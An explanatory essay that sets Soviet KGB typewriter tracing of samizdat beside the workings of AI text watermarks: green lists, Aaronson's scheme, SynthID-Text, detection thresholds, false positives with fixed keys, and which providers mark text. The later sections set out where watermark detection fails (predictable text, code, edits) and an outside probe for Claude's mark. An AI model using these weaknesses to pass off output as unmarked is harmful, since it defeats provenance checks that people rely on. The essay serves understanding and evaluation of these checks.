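Each defect is exactly as common as before, and there are a hundred times as many coincidences.

New York's highest court considered a calculation of this kind in 1915. The prosecution accused a lawyer of typing the words "the same" into an affidavit on his office Underwood. His defence pointed out that typewriters often have defects like those visible in the typed words. A mathematics professor answered that the chance of finding all of them on another machine was one in four billion. He had multiplied assumed probabilities, such as an even chance that a letter slants. Judge Hogan objected that nobody had observed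 how often the defects occur, and that the professor had ignored the typist's effect on whether a defect shows. The court ordered a new trial.

Judge Seabury, dissenting in *People v. Risley*, thought the professor had done no harm, because the comparison rested on eleven defects in six different letters and any intelligent person could see that another typewriter was very unlikely to have them all. He was probably right about that. But people cannot tell by common sense whether the chance is one in a few thousand or one in four thousand million. The difference matters when searching a register of 20,000 machines, where a chance of one in a few thousand would be expected to produce several false matches.

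The same fault appeared half a century later in a California robbery case. In *People v. Collins*, Sullivan (1968) overturned the conviction after the prosecution had put the chance of another couple fitting the witnesses' description at 1 in 12 million. Futility Closet's *Numbers Game* (2009) recounts that the prosecution had no statistical evidence for the probabilities of the six details in the description, and multiplied them without allowing for any connection between them.

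Vinberg gave no frequencies for any defect. A large register could have supplied them, since a clerk could count how many sheets on file had a raised "е" and how many of those also had a chipped "к".

### Testing one suspect and searching the whole register

The strength of a match also depends on how investigators found the typewriter. Suppose an informer names a typist, and the examiner tests only that person's machine. If it is the wrong machine, the chance that it matches anyway is 1 in 125,000, assuming independent defects and no deliberate imitation. If the informer's tip had already made it 50% likely that this was the right typewriter, a match raises the odds to 125,000 to 1.

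Now suppose there is no informer, and the examiner compares the page with all 20,000 sheets. If the real source is one of the unsampled machines, there is still about a 15% chance that at least one innocent owner's typewriter will match. When exactly one sheet matches, the probability that it is the right one follows from the same formula as for the town with 300 unsampled typewriters:

1 / (1 + 10,000/125,000) ≈ 0.93

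If the examiner makes no mistakes, the risk of accusing the wrong owner is about 7%. An officer who told a court that the risk was 1 in 125,000 would be understating it by a factor of more than 9,000.

The full search does have one advantage over testing only the informer's suspect. If the defects are linked, about sixteen innocent machines in the register should match the page, and finding so many matches would show the examiner that the combination was much more common than it seemed.

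Comparing sheets is also slow. At three minutes a sheet, 20,000 comparisons would take 1,000 hours, and a tired examiner might well miss the right one. Any match the examiner then found in the rest of the search would be a coincidence.

### How often examiners are wrong

There are very few measured error rates for typewriter examination. SWGDOC states that an examiner who follows its procedure can "reliably reach an opinion" about the source of a document, but gives no figure for how often such opinions are wrong.

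The Forensic Sciences Foundation's *Laboratory Proficiency Testing Program Report No. 20* (1977) gives the results of a test sent to 144 American laboratories. Each received a threatening letter and its envelope, with samples from three typewriters at the victim's workplace. Seventy-four laboratories returned results, 19 said that they did not examine documents, and 51 never answered.

The envelope came from a Royal upright typewriter. Sixty-six laboratories identified it, seven could not decide, and none chose the wrong machine. One other laboratory had not received the envelope. The letter was more difficult. It came from an IBM Selectric, which has no typebars and carries all its letters on a removable ball. The ball had at least five defects, including an "m" without its middle serif and a "t" with a shortened crossbar. Thirty-nine laboratories gave the right answer and 26 could not decide.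 The remaining nine, or 12%, said none of the three machines had typed it. Counting those nine as wrong may be a little harsh, because the organisers themselves wrote only that the same ball had "possibly" been on the same typewriter.

The laboratories also had trouble with a class characteristic, the spacing of the characters. The letter was typed at twelve characters to the inch, and one of the other typewriters could not type at that spacing. Only 53 laboratories ruled that machine out, although measuring the spacing with a ruler should have been enough to do so.

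The Royal is the better guide to samizdat because the Erikas and other portables people used also had typebars. But the test doesn't show how well an examiner would have done with a register, because there were only three machines to choose from and the right one was always among them. The Forensic Sciences Foundation never sent out a page from a typewriter outside the set while including a similar machine of the same model, which is when a register search goes wrong. Even for the test as it was run, no false matches in 73 attempts is compatible with an underlying false-match rate of up to about 4%.

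Researchers have since tested handwriting examiners more severely. In an FBI-funded study reported by Scientific American, 86 examiners each made 100 comparisons. In 56 of these, the samples came from different people, and the examiners wrongly declared a match in 3.1% of such cases. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for typewriter identification, or any error rate for Soviet examiners.

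## From the machine to the person: what the KGB achieved

A correct match identified the typewriter that had produced a page. KGB officers still had to find out who had used the machine and whether that person had composed the text or copied it.

### The secretary's typewriter

Mikoyan describes one apparent success at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO) in Moscow, where he was working when he wrote. The KGB traced an illegal journal that advocated "socialism with a human face" to a typewriter belonging to the director's secretary, who had let her son-in-law use it. Only a few dozen copies existed, but five or six young people went to jail for a year, and the director fired the secretary.

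Even if this is exactly what happened, the typewriter explains only part of it. A typeface sample from the institute could have led officers to the secretary's desk, but if they had stopped there, they would have arrested the wrong person. To find her son-in-law, they needed somebody to tell them who had borrowed the machine, and they then had to connect him with the others.

Mikoyan gives no names or date, but his story closely resembles the case of the Young Socialists, a circle of left-wing intellectuals. *The Generation of Allende and Solidarność* (Wilson, 2021), a doctoral thesis based on archives and interviews with former members, reconstructs the group's history. Its two leaders, Andrei Fadin and Pavel Kudiukin, worked at IMEMO. Their main journal, *Varianty* ("Variants"), ran to four issues of six copies each, 24 in all. *Socialists & Religious Activists, Apr ’82 (64.3)* (A Chronicle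 of Current Events, 1982) records the arrest of five men in Moscow on 6 April 1982, all charged under Article 70. Fadin later said in an interview, *Andrei Fadin (samizdat), 1994* (Fadin, 1994), that the authorities held five of them for 13 months and then pardoned them without a trial. The institute, the politics, the number of copies and the time in jail all fit, so Mikoyan was very probably writing about this case.

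The typewriter in Mikoyan's version fits Wilson's account less well. According to Wilson, the main typist was Olga Ivanova, who worked at home on her own East German Erika. She had taken over the typing after Fadin alarmed her by planning to pay an outsider. Kudiukin's neighbour and his younger sister also typed, and Wilson does not describe any of the three women as the director's secretary. Mikoyan's version may still be partly true. At least one other member made further copies of the circle's journals, so someone could also have made copies on the secretary's machine. Mikoyan, writing nearly twenty years later, could have mistaken the source of one copy for the source of the journal.

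The KGB had other ways to find the circle. Members later suspected that an acquaintance who had encouraged Fadin and Kudiukin to go underground in 1977 was a provocateur, though the files that might confirm this are closed. In January 1980 the KGB summoned Boris Kagarlitsky, who ran the circle's second journal, and told him to stop publishing it. Officers also obtained some issues of *Varianty*, copied them and returned them without the group noticing. An informer overheard a friend of the two leaders say that the party was incapable of governing.

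Fadin guessed that the investigation had started with the circle's contact with a left-wing journal in Paris, but he never learned who the KGB's sources were. He was probably wrong about how it started, because the members prepared their answers to the journal's questions in the summer of 1981, more than a year after Kagarlitsky's warning. The contact may still explain the timing of the arrests, since the KGB approved criminal proceedings in March 1982, the month the interview came out.

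After the arrests, interrogations widened the case. Kudiukin began to testify at the end of April, and Fadin and Kagarlitsky followed a month later. Their evidence led to the arrest of Mikhail Rivkin, a mining engineer who trained new members in secrecy and handled exchanges of samizdat. Rivkin neither wrote for *Varianty* nor typed it, so tracing a typewriter would not have led to him. He refused to ask for a pardon and received the heaviest sentence in the case, seven years' imprisonment followed by five years of exile.

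Members of the circle took typewriter tracing seriously. Vladimir Pribylovskii, a history student who had produced samizdat on a typewriter, withdrew his diploma thesis from his faculty's storage in the days after the arrests. He was afraid the KGB would connect it with the typed copies he assumed officers had seized. Universities and offices were full of signed, dated typing that nobody had collected as a sample. A thesis would have given the KGB the name of a person who had used the machine, which a sheet in a register often lacked.

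### The leaflets in Sverdlovsk

In Sverdlovsk the KGB knew that two sets of leaflets came from one typewriter, but it found the writers by other means. The first set appeared in November 1969 and the second, with a different text, on 26 April 1970. Officers collected 14 copies of the second set and established that they came from the same foreign portable typewriter as the first. Both sets were signed "Executive body of the party 'Free Russia'". On 1 May identical leaflets appeared in the city of Serov.

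The signature already suggested that one group was responsible for both sets, but anyone who had read the first leaflet could have copied the name. Using the same typewriter would have been much harder, so the match made an imitator unlikely. It also meant that evidence about either set would help with both. The match could not identify the typewriter's owner unless somebody had taken a sample from that particular portable.

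According to Mitrokhin, officers narrowed the suspects down to 176 students. Local witnesses then told them that one student, Uzlov, had belonged to a youth organisation called the "Revolutionary Workers' Party", later renamed "Free Russia". This linked the signature on the leaflets to real people. The leaders, Nikolay Shaburov and Victor Pestov, had written the text and recruited others to distribute it. The authorities arrested and convicted members of the group.

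The KGB had also estimated from the content that the author was about 17 to 20 years old. Shaburov was born in 1945 and Pestov in 1946, so in November 1969 they were between 22 and 24. The estimate may have helped by directing attention to students, but an officer who applied it strictly would have ruled out both of them. The typewriter comparison was sounder evidence, but it did not help the investigation identify anyone. It could have become useful again at the end if officers had found the portable in someone's room and typed a sample on it. Mitrokhin does not mention whether they found it.

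### The KGB's totals

National figures come from two secret reports to the party's Central Committee. In the KGB's *On the Results of Search for Authors of Anti-Soviet Anonymous Documents* (1976), its chairman, Yuri Andropov, counted 10,206 anonymous documents by 1,629 authors for 1975. The KGB had identified 1,277 authors, or 78% of that number. In a later report (1988), the KGB counted 1,663 people who had helped to prepare or distribute anonymous material in 1987, and 1,312 identified authors, or 79%.

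Neither percentage is a success rate for typewriter tracing. The totals cover anonymous documents of all kinds, including handwritten ones, and the 1987 figure also includes people who wrote graffiti. Neither report gives separate figures for typed documents or for each way the KGB found the authors, whether through a typewriter, an informer, handwriting or a confession.

The overall rate could hide a much lower rate for authors who typed. In an invented example, 1,200 of the 1,629 authors in 1975 wrote by hand and 429 typed. If the KGB identified 1,150 of the first group and 127 of the second, the total would match the 1,277 it reported. The overall rate would still be 78%, but the rate for those who typed would be only 30%. The KGB might also have found some of those 127 through informers rather than by tracing their typewriters.

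Andropov's own breakdown shows that the results varied a great deal with the kind of document.

| Kind of document, 1975 | Total counted | By identified authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pamphlets | 6,476 | 3,210 | 50% |
| Letters | 3,255 | 3,045 | 94% |
| Petitions | 475 | 347 | 73% |
| All documents | 10,206 | 6,602 | 65% |

The KGB identified who wrote nearly all the letters but only half the pamphlets. A letter usually has a postmark and an addressee, and the writer may mention a grievance that only a few people share. A pamphlet left on a staircase provides far fewer clues. This probably explains the difference, though Andropov did not comment on it, and it would account for the high overall rate even without typewriter tracing.

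The figures also conflict. Subtracting the identified authors and their documents from the year's totals leaves 352 people and 3,604 documents. Yet Andropov also wrote that on 1 January 1976 the KGB was looking for 964 people who had distributed more than 14,000 documents in 1975, more than that year's total. If all 964 were in addition to the 1,277 people the KGB had identified, the success rate would fall to 57%. Some of the 964 may have been left over from earlier years, although the report ties them to 1975. The English translation may also have lost a distinction that was clear in Russian.

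The total of 1,629 authors has a similar problem. To count people it had not identified, the KGB must have estimated which anonymous documents came from the same hand or the same machine. Typewriter comparison could have been quite useful, as it was in Sverdlovsk, but the KGB might have counted one person with two typewriters as two authors, or three friends sharing a machine as one. The two numbers for 1987 also cover different groups, because the larger one includes people who only distributed material and the smaller one counts authors.

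Many of the people the KGB identified were probably not very careful. Of the 1,277 identified in 1975, 219 were pupils at high schools or trade schools and 197 were pensioners. The KGB attributed 162 cases to mental illness and 112 to "thuggish" or otherwise immoral attitudes. These labels are hardly neutral, but the list suggests that most of those identified were not experienced samizdat publishers.

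Few of those identified faced a criminal case. The KGB charged 76 people in 1975, about 6% of the authors it had identified, and 66 stood trial in 1987. Far more received what the KGB called prophylactic or preventive measures, usually a warning about the consequences of continuing. Officers gave such warnings to 715 people in 1975. They could do so without meeting the standard of proof required of document examiners by Soviet textbooks. A possible match might have been enough to frighten someone, even if it would have been weak evidence in court.

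### Machines that led nowhere

Some typewriters were missing from the register, such as the East German one that Mikoyan's father had received as a gift. Mikoyan calls it the only typewriter he knew of that the KGB could not trace. He evidently believed the register was nearly complete, but he had no way to check.

Ivanova's Erika may have been another, if someone had brought it home from East Germany without reporting it. That would have protected her only until the KGB had reason to suspect her. *A Chronicle of Current Events* lists an Olga Ivanova among eight people whose homes officers searched on the day of the arrests. They could have typed a sample in her flat, but by then they had already identified the journal's editors.

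Sometimes the KGB could narrow the search without any sample. Burinskaitė describes how it linked five issues of two underground Lithuanian periodicals, *Aušra* ("Dawn") and the *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania*, to a single typewriter. The machine had a typeface called 6-LIT, made by a factory in Ryazan. This was only a class characteristic, but production had begun fairly recently and only about 150 sets had reached the specialised shop in Vilnius. The KGB told its officers to find out who had bought them, question repair-shop mechanics and ask whether any complete typewriters with 6-LIT type had been on sale. A list of 150 sets would have been far easier to check than a register of every machine in the republic. However, Burinskaitė reports no result from the search, and the list would have missed any typewriter fitted with the type elsewhere in the Soviet Union.

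A match was less informative when several people could use the machine. At Linas, a production association in Panevėžys, an employee typed copies of anti-Soviet texts on the firm's typewriters, and the KGB blamed poor storage and supervision. A sample from Linas would have led officers to the right building, but not told them which of the people with access to the room had typed the texts. If a typewriter had been stolen, even a perfect match would have led to the victim of the theft. In one such case, the KGB investigated a typewriter stolen from an art institute's training print shop and whether the suspect might have helped distribute anonymous leaflets.

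Readers made the search even harder by retyping what they received, because the new copies carried the traces of their own typewriters instead of the original one. The Bukovsky Archive's *The Stalinist void* describes people retyping articles and even entire books, and says samizdat had millions of readers, though nobody can give an exact figure. The Young Socialists had tried to limit the circulation of *Varianty* by making only six copies of each issue. Even so, by 1982 about a hundred copies of their two journals existed, and the prosecution said that the KGB had found some as far away as Leningrad, Kiev and Smolensk. If the Smolensk copy had been retyped, a perfect laboratory examination would have led to a reader whom the editors had perhaps never met.

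A reader was still useful to the KGB, because officers could ask who had supplied the text and then ask that person the same question. But this worked only if each person knew the answer and was willing to give it. The Young Socialists used false names with members they did not already know, partly to make such questioning less productive. The false names worked imperfectly, since many members had studied together and knew each other anyway.

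The Lithuanian *Chronicle* survived years of such searches. Burinskaitė writes that finding its typewriters was one of the KGB's main concerns, because officers hoped to trace the many copies to their source. By the time of the mass searches and arrests in 1973, the KGB had found more than 15 typewriters, six homemade presses and two photocopiers. In 1979 it was still sending new issues for examination. The laboratory in Vilnius could not identify the copying paper the publishers had used, so officers did not know what kind of copier to look for, and the KGB's Lithuanian chairman had to ask Moscow for help.

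### Informers and the laboratory

In 1959 a KGB officer writing in the service's in-house journal set out the five basic tools for dealing with anti-Soviet activity: informers, physical surveillance, the secret opening of mail, background checks, and bugging and similar devices. He did not list the examination of documents. Hornsby (2025) quotes this list in *Watching, Listening and Learning*, a study of the KGB's informers in Lithuania during the 1950s and 1960s, and adds that report after report called informers the "main weapon".

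Hornsby studied informers, so he was bound to find them everywhere in the files. Burinskaitė's view carries more weight because she studied the technical methods. She too considers informers the KGB's most important tool, although she thinks technical methods sometimes gathered information more effectively. The KGB's reports contain no statistics on how often it used each technical method, but in the surviving case files on resisters she most often found physical surveillance and bugging.

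Informers were fewer and less reliable than their reputation suggested. In 1959 the Lithuanian KGB had 2,904, roughly one for every thousand inhabitants. Ten years later it had 20 at the Kaunas polytechnic, among 8,000 students and nearly 1,200 staff. In the Šiauliai region it used 40 informers to look for former partisans, and more than half of them produced nothing. A review in February 1964 found that the Lithuanian KGB had 28 unsolved investigations into especially dangerous state crimes. However, officers could get a name from an informer who knew the right people, but not from a typewriter.

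The KGB could also identify people by checking the mail. According to Burinskaitė, it began investigating some people because of what it read in their letters, and sometimes arrested them. This worked best with people who signed their letters or wrote to someone already under observation. If a letter was anonymous, officers could at least learn where and when it was mailed.

In the Lithuanian files Burinskaitė describes, the KGB often started with a suspect and then looked for the typewriter, the reverse of the order Mikoyan describes. In 1975 an informer reported that the priest Juozas Zdebskis had acquired a new machine, and the KGB gave instructions to obtain a sample of its type through government offices. In another case the KGB learned from a hidden microphone that a man had a secret typewriter, and officers then set about comparing its type with that of an anonymous document.

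Testing a single machine kept the risk of a chance match low and made a negative result useful. In 1976 the KGB in Kaunas obtained the type of a machine through an informer and compared it with anonymous leaflets. They did not match, so officers could look elsewhere. In 1980 examiners compared the *Chronicle* with typewriters that the KGB had confiscated from several flats. They also considered whether either of two women had typed it, and concluded from the characteristics of the typing that other people had.

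The KGB could clear suspects without getting closer to the author. In 1972, for a Kaunas search file code-named "Licemer" ("Hypocrite"), experts examined the author's handwriting, which imitated printed letters, and decided that he was probably a grown man from Vilnius or Kaunas, perhaps an office worker who travelled a good deal. They were unsure about his education, because his vocabulary suggested a university degree but his mistakes suggested otherwise. Four years later the KGB was still looking for him. Burinskaitė writes that such searches often seemed hopeless and that many authors were never found.

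The KGB nevertheless kept investing in typewriter comparison. In January 1983 it ordered its local units in Lithuania to collect samples from enterprises, military sites and privately owned machines, for comparison with a catalogue of type it already held. The order is good evidence that the catalogue existed and that the KGB thought it worth extending, but it does not show how many authors the catalogue had helped to find.

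The KGB may have valued typewriter matches partly because it could show them to a court. Hornsby explains that an informer's evidence was generally not admissible. In one case, an informer noticed an incriminating diary hidden in a suspect's home. The KGB then obtained a search warrant and officially "discovered" the diary so that it could be used as evidence. Burinskaitė likewise notes that officers had to "legalise" information from secret methods before they could use it openly. A laboratory report on a typewriter would have suited this purpose, because the KGB could use it to explain how a text led to a suspect without mentioning an informer or a microphone.

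The story of the secretary's typewriter may have begun in this way. The KGB had known about the Young Socialists for two years and had secretly copied their journal. It is unlikely to have told the staff of IMEMO how. Fadin also believed that hardliners used the case to try to remove the institute's director, Nikolai Inozemtsev, and a typewriter in his secretary's office would have been convenient to blame. There is no direct evidence for this, but an informer could have given the KGB the names before it correctly matched the machine and told everyone about the match.

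## How a watermark is put into AI text and detected

Unlike a typewriter examiner, the designer of a watermark can calculate how often the pattern would appear by chance. Researchers developed the main methods between 2022 and 2024. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now mark text with versions of these methods.

### The green list

The easiest method to follow is the one that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It repeats four steps for every token:

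1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or more.
2. The software combines the key with the preceding token to set the starting point of a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green part and a red part.
4. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

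The split depends on the key and the preceding token. The same pair always produces the same split, so a detector can rebuild the lists later without the model or the user's prompt. A different preceding token produces a different split.

In the earlier weather sentence, "grey" has a probability of 45%, "overcast" 35% and all other words together 20%. Suppose "overcast" is green, "grey" is red, and the other words' probability is split evenly between green and red. With δ = 2, the software multiplies each green token's weight by e², or about 7.4, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. "Overcast" rises to 67% and "grey" falls to 12%. If a token is nearly certain, its probability barely changes. For example, if "Mathematica" has a probability of 99.9% and is red, the model will still choose it more than 99% of the time.

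Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that bans red tokens. This makes detection simple but would sometimes prevent a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

To test a text, the detector goes through it token by token, rebuilds each list and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit green about as often as chance predicts. The score measures how far the count exceeds that:

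z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where G is the number of green tokens counted, T is the number of tokens tested, and g is the green share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation. With 200 tokens and g = 0.5, chance predicts 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 140, then z = 40 / 7.1 ≈ 5.7. Chance alone would produce a score that high about 8 times in a billion.

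A single green token is very weak evidence, like a typewriter defect that half of all machines have. Many green tokens together can be strong evidence, but only if they are independent, the same assumption that invalidated the professor's calculation in the 1915 typewriter case. Repeated phrases violate this assumption. If a text uses "of the" ten times, "the" is green all ten times or red all ten times. In an extreme hypothetical case, the 200 tokens consist of 50 pairs that each occur four times. The standard deviation doubles, z falls to 2.8, and the probability of a chance match rises to about 1 in 430. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its tests of the green-list method by counting each distinct pair only once.

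Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their watermark on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a language model that was small even in 2023. The passages had 159.5 green tokens on average. With a threshold of z = 4 (a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000), the detector found the watermark in 98.4% of the passages. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had few plausible next tokens, typically because it was reproducing text from its training data.

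### Leaving the average unchanged

The green list makes a model choose its most likely word slightly less often and weaker candidates more often. In the weather sentence, "grey" and "overcast" can each be green or red, which makes four combinations. If the other words always divide evenly between green and red, the average probability of "grey" across the four falls from 45% to 40%, while that of the other words rises from 20% to 26%. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes this drawback as modest but measurable.

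In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a way to avoid it. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number u between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. It then picks the token with the largest value of

u^(1/p)

where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose "grey" receives u = 0.5 and "overcast" u = 0.6. The values are 0.5^(1/0.45) ≈ 0.21 and 0.6^(1/0.35) ≈ 0.23, so "overcast" wins unless some other word has a higher value still. A likely word can win with a middling u, whereas an unlikely one needs a u close to 1. Over all the values that u could take, every token wins exactly as often as its probability requires, and "grey" still comes up 45% of the time.

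The chosen tokens still tend to have high values of u, and anyone with the key can recalculate those values. The detector adds up −ln(1 − u) over all the tokens. The average per token is 1 in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

The drawback is repetition. The key and the preceding tokens together determine the next word, so a model that returns to the same few words will tend to continue in the same way. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues found in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that both Aaronson's scheme and the green list could noticeably distort answers to requests such as one for a list of 20 movies.

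Their own method takes its random numbers from a long secret list kept by the provider instead of computing them from the text. The provider starts at a random place in the list for each response and uses one entry per token. As long as it does not reuse any entries, the responses have the same distribution as ordinary output. The detector has no record of where in the list a response began, so it slides the text along the list to find the best fit. It then repeats the search with freshly drawn lists to estimate how often chance produces a fit as good. With 99 fresh lists, the lowest probability this test can give is 1 in 100.

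Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect the mark in 35 tokens from either of two models, but only at that 1-in-100 level, which is much looser than z = 4. They acknowledge that if the provider never reuses the list, the detector's running time must grow with the number of responses. That would be a serious obstacle for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the basis of the watermarks in both Gemini and Claude, chooses each token by a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with three rounds in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The software combines the key with the last few tokens (four in their experiments) to compute a score of 0 or 1 for each token in each round. It draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, so the same token may appear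 several times, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first-round score advances, with ties settled at random. The four winners go on to the second round, which uses different scores, and the winner of the third round becomes the next token.

One round of the weather example shows why the average stays the same. In this example, the other words divide evenly between scores of 0 and 1. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, the round raises "overcast" from 35% to 54% and lowers "grey" from 45% to 25%. If the scores are reversed, "grey" rises to 65% and "overcast" falls to 16%. These two cases average to the original 45% for "grey" and 35% for "overcast", as do the two cases in which both words have the same score.

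The average stays unchanged only when each match has exactly two competitors. More competitors make the mark stronger but shift the average, as the green list does. Google put the two-competitor version, which Dathathri and colleagues call non-distortionary, into Gemini. The software also leaves a token unmarked if the same run of preceding tokens has already occurred in the response. Otherwise the watermark would favor the same tokens each time, and the model could get stuck in a loop.

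The simplest way to detect the watermark is to average all the scores. Unmarked text should average one half. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds, so a text of 200 tokens has 6,000 scores. Later rounds contribute less than early ones because each round leaves less choice for the next.

To test whether the watermark affected quality, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to the same model without it, then compared how users rated the answers. Over about 20 million responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment did not test the detector. Thumbs ratings are also a crude measure of quality, since a user may approve of an answer without noticing that its wording is a little flat.

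In a smaller experiment, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark added 0.57% to the time the model took to generate each token.

Google ran both experiments on its own method, but Nemecek and colleagues have since reached a similar result independently. They applied the open-source version of SynthID-Text to two open-weight models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. This is good evidence about the method but less direct evidence about Claude or Gemini, because outsiders cannot obtain the same model's output with and without the mark.

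### Short and predictable text

All these methods need places where more than one word would do. Under Aaronson's scoring rule, if the next token has a probability of 1, the model picks it whatever its u, so it adds 1 to the score on average, the same as in unmarked text. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, the model picks the one with the higher u, which adds 1.5 on average.

Suppose that a share f of a text's T tokens are even choices between two words and the rest are forced. The expected surplus is 0.5 × f × T, while the standard deviation by chance is √T. The surplus therefore reaches four standard deviations when

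T = (8 / f)²

| Share of tokens with a choice | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| All | 64 |
| Half | 256 |
| A quarter | 1,024 |
| A tenth | 6,400 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because real text has a mixture of wide and narrow choices. But predictability makes a watermark much harder to detect, since a text with a tenth as many choices has to be a hundred times as long to give the same confidence.

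A model has little choice of words when it gives facts, names and dates, and none when it quotes accurately. A passage it recites word for word is identical to the human original. Proofread text is also hard to watermark because nearly all the words are the user's. Anthropic writes that the few corrections may not be enough for the watermark to be detected.

Code is mostly predictable too, though a programmer can word the comments freely. Nemecek and colleagues found that detection of SynthID-Text in code was close to chance. The watermark lowered correctness by three percentage points in one of their two models and had no measurable effect on the other. Many users had complained that Anthropic's watermark would ruin their code, but these results suggest that unreliable detection is the bigger problem.

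Detection also depends on the model. Kuditipudi and colleagues could detect the watermark in only about a quarter of the answers from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, even at the 1-in-100 level and with a median answer length of about 100 tokens. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow the range of likely words further. The 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues achieved with OPT-1.3B is therefore a poor guide to detection rates for a current chatbot.

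OpenAI's watermark detector catches about 80% of unedited 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, according to company figures reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. United Nations University points out that the glossary of the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking excludes text under 200 tokens.

### False positives with a fixed key

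A detector with a target of 1% can wrongly flag more than 1% of human writing, because the guarantee is usually an average over all the keys that a provider could have drawn. The soundness condition of Vaikuntanathan and colleagues is an average of this kind. In practice, the provider draws one key and uses it on everything. Dao and colleagues give the example of a scheme in which 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, but a provider that drew one of the bad keys would wrongly flag human text at ten times the advertised rate.

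A green-list key could be bad if it happens to make several of the most common word pairs in English green. Ordinary prose would then score too high in one document after another. Testing more documents would not average out the error, because those pairs stay green.

Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several methods. They rebuilt textGrain, OpenAI's watermark, from the company's technical report. Its false-positive rate averaged close to the advertised 1%, but it was much higher for some keys. For SynthID-Text, the detector they believe companies use relies on a trained score, with a threshold set from a sample of unmarked text. That threshold is reliable only if the texts people later submit resemble the sample. On Python code, every key they tried produced more false positives than it should have.

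Nobody outside the companies knows whether the keys now in use are good or bad, or what text the companies used to set their thresholds. The results for code are still a reason for caution, since code is where a real watermark is hardest to find and it also produced false detections.

One remedy is to use a stricter threshold. To keep the overall risk at 1%, a provider can allow a 0.5% chance of having drawn a bad key and a 0.5% false-positive rate for good keys. The detector should then flag a text only if the calculated probability of a chance match is below 0.5% × 0.5%, or 1 in 40,000. This is close to the threshold of z = 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in 2023. With a stricter threshold, the detector misses more marked text. The remedy also does not work for a detector whose threshold comes from sample texts, as SynthID-Text's probably does.

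Even an accurate false-positive rate can mislead someone who screens many documents, for the same reason that searching 20,000 typeface samples was riskier than testing one suspect's machine. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) imagine a platform that checks a million documents, of which 0.1% have a watermark. A detector that catches 90% of the watermarked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find about 900 watermarked documents and raise 999 false alarms, so more than half of its positive results would be wrong.

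### Which providers mark their text

The EU's marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). About 190 organisations have signed the code of practice, including Meta and Microsoft. Signing does not prove that a company watermarks its text, because watermarking is only one of the techniques the code accepts. The three providers below have said they watermark text.

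Google has watermarked text in the Gemini app since 2024. It also watermarks text that developers get through its programming interface (API), according to *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Someone replying on the company's behalf first denied this, then corrected the answer after checking with colleagues. Google offers no public tool for detecting the watermark in text. Its open-source detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys. Google is developing a text detector for its cloud customers, with no release date.

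In early December 2026 Anthropic listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The mark may be unreliable in six of the older models if a customer changes certain settings, such as the temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens. The detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it, as can some companies that have to check their own Claude output. A university could apply, but a student it accused of using Claude would not qualify as an individual.

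Anthropic describes a positive result as a signal that Claude may have generated or processed the text, and calls it "not fully conclusive".

OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026. Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that the company would add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can switch it on. OpenAI is giving researchers access to the detector first.

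The paper *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes the method as a cross between the green list and Aaronson's scheme. Like Aaronson's, it leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged. But it sets aside part of the choice for ordinary randomness, under what OpenAI calls an entropy budget, so the model repeats itself less. This leaves less evidence for the detector. OpenAI nevertheless says textGrain "matched or exceeded" other approaches such as SynthID-Text, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

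### Looking for Claude's mark without the key

Most people have to rely on the providers' claims that the marks are there. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to check Claude for a watermark from outside. With a fixed key, the same preceding tokens always push the next choice in the same direction. The test therefore had Claude write a sentence ending in a run of digits and then pick one of four words, such as the names of fruits. If particular digits shifted the choice in the same way regardless of the rest of the sentence, a watermark could be the reason.

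Ten versions of this test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The watermark may still be present, because the test fails if the software treats digits in the prompt as already used and so leaves the next word unmarked. Desyatirikov showed this on an open-weight model.

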